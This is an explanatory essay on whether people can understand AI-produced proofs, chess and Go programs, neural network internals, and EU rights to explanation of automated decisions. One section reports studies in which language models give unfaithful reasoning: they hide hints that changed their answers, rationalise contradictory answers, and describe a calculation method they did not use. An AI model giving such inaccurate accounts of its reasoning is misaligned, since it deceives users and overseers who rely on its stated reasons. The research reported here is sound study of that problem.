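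The tool didn't seem to help students put the steps of a proof back in order. They placed 59% correctly after using the tool and 64% after using the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions also favoured the tool somewhat, since several were about examples and links between steps, which it displays. Students rated the worked examples as the most useful feature, and a simpler program without Lean might provide those just as well.

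The proofs were short and algebraic, and the researchers had to adjust their prompts for one pair. When they tried another theorem, the written proof factored n² − 1 while the Lean version substituted n = 2k + 1, a mismatch similar to the one in the Navier–Stokes proof. A tool like this would mislead readers if it linked a written step to a formal step that proved something else. With only sixteen students and four easy theorems, the study gives little evidence about whether the tool could help with a 166-page paper.

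### Whether anything rewards a readable proof

Gamburd predicts that AI systems will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He thinks the 166 Navier–Stokes pages are probably still readable, but says of AI that "nothing in the way it is trained prefers a legible proof". A proof checker can automatically verify whether a system has succeeded, so developers can use the result as a reward millions of times. The system gets the same reward for a correct proof however tangled it is.

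He is right about the checker, as the Navier–Stokes mismatches illustrate. But proofs can be clear without a reward for clarity, because other influences also shape them. One strong influence is that current models learned mathematics largely from texts people wrote for each other, so they tend to use concepts people already have. This is why the quasi-Riemann and unit distance proofs are readable, even though neither was as simple as it could have been.

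These two successes are a biased sample, because experts write about the proofs they manage to understand. A better test would be to draw manuscripts at random from OpenAI's October release, give specialists a fixed time with each, and see how many they could explain. The first version of the Riemann proof would probably have failed this test, but the proof became much shorter once people and AI systems set out to simplify it.

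Developers could reward clarity directly, but having people judge it takes a lot of work. A kernel can check a formal proof without human effort, while *Explorable Proofs* needed students, an instructor and other graders to compare explanations of four simple theorems. Developers could instead train an AI system to judge clarity, but it might favour proofs that are clear only to other AI systems.

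Gamburd's forecast is more plausible for a system that never learns from human mathematics. He describes a test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a prover must settle a conjecture by Ramanujan without any outside data or theory. Sarnak named the test after AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. He expects the prover to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people developed over decades. If it succeeded, mathematicians might know that the conjecture was true without knowing why.

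## What chess players can learn from superhuman programs

Chess players have had years to study programs that learned nothing from people. They also have *endgame tablebases*, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A player allowed to consult a tablebase can avoid spoiling any won position it covers.

### Working backwards from checkmate

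Most chess programs look ahead from the position on the board. A program that builds a tablebase starts at the end of the game:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the positions in which Black is checkmated.
3. It marks every position from which White can reach a marked one in a single move.
4. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked ones.
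5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, each time further from checkmate, until it finds nothing new. It then does the same for Black's wins. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's turn. If White's king goes to c6, Black's king can move only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7, respectively. The program finds the two checkmates first, then the positions just before them, and eventually marks the original position as a win in two moves.

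A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so the program needs the tables for those pieces too.

A second program can check the finished table without repeating this work. If an entry gives a win in thirteen moves, counting both sides, then some move must lead to a position that the opponent loses in twelve, and no move may lead to a faster win. If every entry agrees with its neighbours in this way, and the checkmates are right, the whole table is right.

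| Pieces | Positions | Size of the compressed table | Reading time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB | about two months |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB | about half a lifetime |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | about 76 lifetimes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | about 8,800 lifetimes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimated) | about 950,000 lifetimes |

These sizes are for the Syzygy tables, which store how far each win is from the next capture or pawn move. Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece set in 2018. It was the first that anyone could use for free, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. An earlier seven-piece set, which stores the distance to checkmate, takes 140 terabytes.

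### Eight pieces

Nobody has built the full eight-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1*, a February 2026 post on the free chess site's blog, says they are "not on the horizon", although de Man estimated in 2020 that they would be affordable within five to ten years. One difficulty is that promoting a pawn turns one ending into another. To evaluate every position with a king, a rook and three pawns against a king, a rook and one pawn, a program must first work out 175 other eight-piece endings that promotion could lead to.

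Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on tablebases for more than twenty years, avoided most of this by choosing positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until one side captures something, which leads to the seven-piece tables. Each table is also much smaller, because the two pawns face each other in only 120 of the 2,256 ways they can stand on the board.

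The resulting tables cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in games, because the game starts with eight opposed pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives. The tables take up about 69 terabytes. Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas of Lichess have also solved some nine-piece positions with two opposed pairs.

The new tables settled some famous games. In the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an ending in which Black had only one move that would draw, a bishop retreat to the corner. It took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the tables confirm it. Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson drew a nine-piece ending in 2023 that White could have won.

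### Wins that nobody can explain

The longest forced win takes 43 moves with four pieces, 262 with six, and 549 with seven. In 2021 Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the stronger side needs 584 moves just to reach a winning capture or promotion. These counts assume the winner always takes the fastest route and the loser resists as long as possible.

Hardly any of these wins would count in a tournament, because either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the international chess federation allowed 75 moves for several endings in which tablebases had found longer wins, but it restored the fifty-move limit in 1992.

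In the 262-move win, a rook and a knight beat two knights. Lewis Stiller, who computed six-piece endings in 1991, found a line from the same position in which the first capture comes at move 243. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé compared playing through such moves to being told the meaning of life in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner.

A short program can generate a table of the best moves in a chess ending without explaining them. In one ending with a rook against a bishop and a blocked pawn on each side, White can force mate in 72 moves by playing the king to h7, and every other move only draws. The table proves this, but someone who wants to know why must look for a pattern in the moves that follow. Some truths have no short explanation, so there may not be a pattern short enough to state.

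Other parts of the same tables have very short explanations. Suppose White has a pawn on a4 and a king too far away to help it, Black has only a king, and it is White's turn. The pawn needs four moves to reach a8, so Black draws if the king can also get to a8 in four moves. A beginner who knows this can judge any such position by counting squares, without the table.

### Getting rules out of the tables

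Players have found some useful rules for endings. When each side has a queen and a rook, for example, the player to move wins about two-thirds of the positions, and whoever gives the first check usually wins. This rule has exceptions, so players still have to search for a move, but it shortens the search. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on tablebase analysis of endings.

Tablebases have also corrected older rules. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed a defensive setup that would let a knight hold out against two bishops. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. According to *A Database as a Second*, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. The article reports that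 the databases had otherwise left grandmaster play "largely unaffected".

ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes several strong players who tried to win with a queen against a database defending with a rook. Apart from a few special positions, the queen can always win the rook or give mate within 31 moves, but these players failed while trying it in a hurry between other things. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old guest of the article's author, said he could win, but he failed too. He thought about it in bed that night, announced at breakfast that he had found the strategy, and then beat the database without a mistake.

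Leko's night with the database is a small example of what Egan hoped for. The database gave him good replies to his moves without reasons, and from those replies he worked out a method he could remember. But he was about to become one of the youngest grandmasters ever, and the ending took at most 31 moves. No one has reported doing the same with a win of several hundred moves.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

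A tablebase stores results, so players have to work out any ideas behind them for themselves. A neural network has to play well in positions that weren't in its training data, so general patterns are useful to it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero combines such a network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search looks ahead along the suggested moves.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without any human games.

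Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, but another possible reading is that these layers just drop whatever the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

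In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that people did not know and then tried to teach them.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in a layer's list (16,384 in one layer they used). Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero had chosen, move by move, with worse lines its search had considered. The weights had to give the chosen line the higher score at every move compared (or the lower score, for plans that avoid something), and their total size had to be as small as possible.

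Suppose the list had only three numbers: 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen line, and 1, 2 and 9 in the worse one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others would separate the two lines. The real calculation involves thousands of numbers and many comparisons at once.

Most of the resulting candidates were useless for teaching, because people knew them already or they applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

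- **Late learning.** They searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there late in its training.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest.
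- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates survived both steps.

A candidate concept could drop out because the earlier version of AlphaZero already knew it or because it was never a general idea, so the 97.6% that dropped out doesn't tell us how many real concepts were impossible to teach. Passing the test shows only that another copy of AlphaZero, with the same kind of network as its teacher, could learn the concept. The search was also limited to concepts that a weighted sum can express.

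### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

Each player first tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 positions, about four for each concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

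| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

If study made no difference and each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four scores would rise one time in sixteen. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, the standard error is at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone is not a very good explanation.

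The cause of the gain is less clear, because no comparison group spent the middle session on something else. The players may have improved because they had got used to the task. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, they may also have started looking for strange moves in general, without grasping the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this second possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, since they look for unobvious moves all the time. The new positions might also have been a little easier.

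Another group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, and the difference between the groups would have shown how much the concepts themselves helped. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, and examples that matched a concept helped much more than random ones. But that result doesn't settle how much the concepts helped the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the human part of their study a "proof of concept", which is about right.

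In one of the test positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then brought it back to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. White comes out better because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defenses. Without that advance, White would be lost.

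AlphaZero combined two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, in a new way. A second position with the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an odd pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored zero out of four before and two out of four afterwards.

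This is partial understanding by the standard used for proofs. The player could apply the idea to a new position about half the time, and anyone can explain what goes wrong in the first example if the pawn stays on its starting square. But neither the players nor the researchers could state the idea generally, and grandmasters called some of the moves "not natural" even after seeing the solutions.

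Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They could try it with Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same design. A larger study could also give the players more time and let them play out their own moves against the program to see why it rejected those moves.

### Go after 2016

The board game Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Professionals have studied with superhuman programs ever since.

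*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) proposed a way to measure the effect. A superhuman program can estimate how much worse a human move is than its own choice. If it gives a player a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player has lost three percentage points. When professionals lose fewer points per move than their predecessors did, their decisions have improved. A program no better than the players couldn't estimate these losses reliably.

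*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that human play improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation.

Much of this improvement could come from memory, since a player who learns a program's opening moves by heart will score well without understanding them. The researchers therefore left out every human move that matched the program's choice, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply. Copying alone can't easily explain that rise, though a memorised opening can lead to positions that are easier to play.

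The scores could also overstate players' improvement, because the programs that score their moves are the same kind they learn from. Players who adopted a program's general style, including any mistaken preferences, would score higher too. This probably accounts for little of the improvement, since the programs beat everyone and their preferences must mostly be sound. It is also uncertain whether trying new moves made the players better or whether studying with the programs caused both changes. The 2023 study leaves that question to later work.

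Unlike the four grandmasters, the Go players had years to practice with the programs. They could give a program a position, try their own move, look at the reply and come back to it the next day, much as Leko did overnight with his queen and rook. They learned part of what the programs could do, apparently without needing anyone to put it into words first. The programs are still far stronger, and neither the chess experiment nor the Go studies show how much of the remaining gap people could close with more time.

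## Model weights and the right to an explanation

Go players have improved by studying programs whose inner workings they never see, but a person refused a loan by an AI system needs to know why. Publishing the system is unlikely to provide that explanation. Several companies let anyone download a language model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, along with the code that uses them. The weights and code determine the probability of every possible output for any input, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

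A language model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the computation is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. Suppose one small unit of the model receives the numbers 2, 5 and 1 and has the weights 0.5, −0.25 and 1. It adds the products 1, −1.25 and 1 and outputs 0.75. The arithmetic is simple, but neither the weights nor the output shows what the unit is for.

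A model with 7 billion weights is small by the standards of 2026. At 8 bits per weight, its file holds 56 billion bits. Reading it at 10 bits per second would take more than three lifetimes of waking hours. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) instead uses ordinary reading speed to estimate that someone who never slept could read about 4 billion bits a year, and so finish the file in 14 years. That estimate overstates how fast people read, because it counts each letter of English as several bits instead of about one. Memorising the file is even less realistic. The record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits, which is 1/240,000 of the file.

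Someone who had read all the weights would know the program but would not have followed a single run of it. Each output token takes about 14 billion operations, because the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 440 years for one token and about 130,000 years for an answer of 300 tokens.

### Why a complete account cannot also be short

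Perhaps somebody could write a description of the model that is just as complete but short enough to read. Suzuki and Wang argue that for useful models this is impossible. They list four conditions that people would like to meet together, and prove that no system can meet them all:

- **A complex environment.** Even with the input in hand, a program that prints the right output must be long on average. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, given the input.
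- **Good performance.** The model gives high probability to the outputs that are in fact right.
- **Complete faithfulness.** From the explanation, a fixed program can calculate the probability that the model gives to every output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- **Interpretability.** People can understand the explanation. This is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use only the fact that an explanation must be fairly short for anyone to understand it.

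The proof rests on an inequality. Leaving out a fixed constant and a small logarithmic term, it is:

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the output

All three quantities are averages, measured in bits. The surprise is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. A probability of 1/2 means a surprise of one bit, 1/4 means two bits and 1/8 means three.

The inequality holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, then use a code that gives likely outputs short names. An output with probability 1/8 gets a name of about three bits. The explanation and the name together form a program that prints the output, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

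Suppose, with invented figures, that the right image from an image generator needs 8 million bits on average and the model's surprise is 3 million bits. A completely faithful explanation for each image must then have at least 5 million bits, or about 700,000 characters, which is the length of a long novel.

The inequality is much weaker for short outputs. A program can print any output by containing a copy of it, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. The inequality therefore cannot require an explanation of a 500-word reply to be much longer than the reply, and it sets no useful minimum length for explaining a loan system's yes-or-no answer. It can require a longer explanation when that explanation must cover a million loan decisions, because the full list of right answers may be very complex.

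Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program runs, a limitation Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. Under their definition, the short program that generates the seven-piece chess tables is a completely faithful explanation of perfect play in those endings. The theorem therefore does not cover short programs with enormously long traces.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. An organisation could instead use a simpler model that it can explain completely, but that model would usually perform worse. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete.

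A critic would drop the same condition from the start, because hardly anyone who asks for an explanation wants to be able to reproduce every probability. A more useful question is how long a mostly faithful explanation must be, which Suzuki and Wang leave to later work.

### Unexplainable and incomprehensible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more pessimistic. It claims that some decisions made by advanced AI are *unexplainable*, meaning that no explanation of them is both completely accurate and comprehensible. It also claims that some are *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of them. The two definitions nearly coincide for a human reader, but the first is about what explanations the system can give and the second is about what people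 can understand. Yampolskiy thinks unexplainability would remain a problem even if the reader were another AI system, because giving it a copy of the model would explain nothing.

His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be useless to the applicant. The system could name the one or two most important facts instead, but the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

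Yampolskiy's arguments for his claims vary in quality. He points out that no method can compress every string of symbols, and infers that some decisions have no shorter description. But a trained model has learned regularities, and the argument doesn't show how much of its behaviour they cover. He compares explanations to proofs, and infers from Gödel's theorem that some decisions have no explanation. But once a computation has finished, its trace is a proof that it gave that output. He also suggests that no person could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250. IQ compares people with one another, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score.

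His best argument is about limited resources. He grants that people and superhuman machines might belong to the same class of computer if they had infinite time. But he argues that in practice people would fail to follow some explanations, just as a finite automaton fails at tasks that need a tape. He cites galactic algorithms as a parallel. Aaronson also compared finite automata with Turing machines, but set no time limit and reached the opposite conclusion.

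The main objection to Yampolskiy is that people rarely need an explanation that is fully accurate in his sense, which means complete as well as correct. A lender might give applicants 40 points for a steady job, 30 for a clean payment record, 15 for five years at one address, 10 for owning a car and 5 for having a landline, and approve anyone with at least 50. An applicant with neither a steady job nor a clean record can score at most 30. The lender can truthfully tell her that lacking both was enough for a refusal, even though this explanation leaves out the other three facts.

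### Finding the shortest sufficient explanation

Those two facts are a *sufficient explanation*, because they fix the result whatever the other facts are. They are also the shortest one, because an applicant who lacked only a steady job could still have reached 60 points, and one who lacked only a clean record could have reached 70. In a points system, a computer can always find the shortest sufficient explanation of a refusal quickly. It lists the missing items, starting with the one worth the most points, and stops when the points from all the other items together can't reach the limit.

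A neural network is much harder to explain, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Suppose a network uses a hundred yes-or-no facts, and someone proposes that two of them were enough for a refusal. To be certain, a computer may have to check that the network still refuses under every combination of the other 98, of which there are about 3 × 10²⁹. At a billion combinations a second, that would take about ten trillion years for one pair of facts, and there are 4,950 possible pairs.

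In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the shortest sufficient explanation is easy for points systems but NP-complete for decision trees, the branching lists of questions that people often recommend because they are readable. *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. For neural networks, finding the shortest sufficient explanation is among the hardest problems in a class believed to be harder than NP, where even checking a proposed solution can take too long.

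These results concern the worst case, and a less demanding user can avoid much of the difficulty. A sufficient explanation can be useful without being the shortest one or holding for every conceivable applicant. If a tester draws 300 realistic applications at random from those that share the two facts, and the network refuses all of them, she can be 95% confident that it refuses at least 99% of such applications. She still can't be certain about rare cases, which may be the ones that matter in a dispute.

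### Attribution graphs

The facts in an application are only a model's inputs. Interpretability researchers also want to know how a model turns inputs into an output. One of their main tools is the *attribution graph*, which traces the influences behind a single output. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes how to build one.

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of the units is hard to read. Researchers therefore train a *replacement model* that imitates parts of the original with a much larger set of *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, software calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External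 Discrepancy* (2026), the contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by its effective weight on the target, so a feature with an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6.

This simple arithmetic is possible because the method keeps part of the model fixed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the method freezes *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one word of the prompt to another. The graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there.

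When researchers give a model the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the attribution graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To produce this summary, a researcher removes the weakest features, reads examples of text that activate the others, and groups those with similar meanings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that this takes one to two researcher-hours per graph. Since each graph covers one output token, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, or a few months of full-time work. Doing the arithmetic by hand would take 130,000 years.

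Patel and colleagues had an AI system do the grouping instead. It writes a description of each feature from five examples of text, sorts the descriptions into groups, and then merges groups that overlap. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

The researchers tested the system on a small model with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the system found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two others, the features were in the graph but the system missed them, and in the last, they were absent from the graph. When the researchers switched these groups off inside the model, the correct answer became less likely, and when they doubled the groups' strength, it became more likely. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

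They also compared the automatic groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read a description of each group and picked which five of ten texts would activate the group. The model was right about 82% of the time for the human groups and 82–84% for the automatic ones, where guessing would give 50%. A language model also wrote the descriptions, so the result shows that the groups are consistent but not how much a person would learn from them.

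Because the method needed less computation, Patel and colleagues could search broadly. They produced graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model choose the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. One was "the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completed with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the snippet doesn't mention water, and the model tended to continue with "of the Flathead River", so it had apparently prepared for the river before naming it.

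The same system did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. It doesn't take into account where in the prompt a feature is active or which features influence which others. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that should help with this by grouping units according to what influences them and what they affect. The paper tests this system on larger models, including on prompts that lead to harmful medical advice.

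The graphs remain incomplete even when their labels are easier to produce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes them as showing a model's steps only "(partially)". Even for short prompts, they capture only a fraction of the computation, and some of what they show may come from the replacement model rather than the original. In 2025, the company's researchers reported that their largest replacement model for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. They also said graphs of a larger model gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

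A feature may also be easy to find and still have no name. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a feature, switch it on and off and measure the effects without being able to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues argue that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so some have no description. This doesn't show that any trained model uses one of these, and they accept that only experiments can settle that. People can learn concepts they lack. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference in a minute. The grandmasters who partly learned AlphaZero's ideas had a harder task, and nobody knows whether some features would be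 impossible for anyone to learn.

### When a model gives its own reasons

A model can also generate an explanation of its answer in words, with very little extra computation. This explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method correctly explains why the answer is 95, but the model had not used it. The written Navier–Stokes proof has a similar fault where it differs from the proof that Lean checked.

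Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be part of the computation, because each new token depends on the earlier ones, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

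In the same year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models with ordinary questions that contained no hints. For example, they asked a model whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time, so at least one set of reasons could not have determined its answer. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

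The same Claude model therefore looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. Chen's team planted hints that a model might have reason not to mention, and counted only the questions on which the hint made a difference. Arcuschin's team could detect unfaithful reasoning only when it led to a contradiction, so they would have missed a model that was consistently swayed by something it never mentioned. Neither figure measures the share of all stated reasons that are faithful, and both studies tested models that are now well behind the best.

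Comparing a model's written reasoning with its computation would be more direct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* does this by building attribution graphs for selected tokens in the reasoning. But the graphs are incomplete, so a mismatch may be due to a gap in the graph rather than a false stated reason.

### A refused phone contract

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so judges have had to decide what counts as an explanation. The Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman in Austria, identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

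The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The Vienna city authorities thought the agency had already said enough and declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

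The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He added a list of other scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

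The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the GDPR. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it had reached. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula corresponds to the program and the description of steps to the trace. A mathematician would similarly find 17 million lines of Lean insufficient as an explanation.

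The agency must instead describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. She needs to understand the reasons for the decision in order to contest it. The words "actually applied" also mean that a plausible account is not enough. If the real assessment differed from the one described to her, the agency must explain the difference.

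The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The lender with the points system could tell its applicant that a clean payment record would have raised her score from 30 to 60, enough for approval. This claim is much easier to check than a sufficient explanation, because a computer only has to run the system once with the changed fact. An applicant seldom needs to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which can still be hard to find when the system is a neural network.

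Such an account can be true and still leave out a lot. A steady job would also have reversed the refusal, and the lender can choose which of the two to mention. The applicant also wouldn't learn whether the rule is fair. If a lender also took points off for certain neighbourhoods, she would need to know that it used her address. This is presumably one reason the judgment also requires an account of the data.

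CK could not run the agency's system herself, so somebody else may have to check what the agency tells her. When a company claims that information a person has requested includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk.

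### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the kinds of *high-risk* AI system listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

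Such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The organisation that used the system must provide them, even if another company built it. The explanations don't have to give a complete account of the model, so the requirement is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem.

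The new right can also apply when a person makes the final decision. CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, although the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Suppose a loan officer reads a language model's recommendation together with other documents and then refuses the loan. Article 86 would require the bank to explain what part the recommendation played. Copying the model's stated reasons would be risky, because they may not be what produced the recommendation. The bank could test those reasons by changing the relevant facts and running the model again.

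Nobody is likely to be able to use Article 86 before the end of 2027. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due on the same day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but a later amendment postponed them. Under the new timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that define the listed systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, because it belongs to the chapter on monitoring and remedies, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until that classification applies. Until then, people who want to know why a credit agency's software rated them badly must rely on the GDPR, as CK did.

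## Checking an answer without following the work

CK wanted reasons because she meant to contest a decision. An engineer who asks a computer to multiply two large tables of numbers usually wants only to know that the answer is right. If she can check the answer with little computation, she may not mind that the original computation was too long to follow, or even that the machine used a method nobody understands.

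### Freivalds's test

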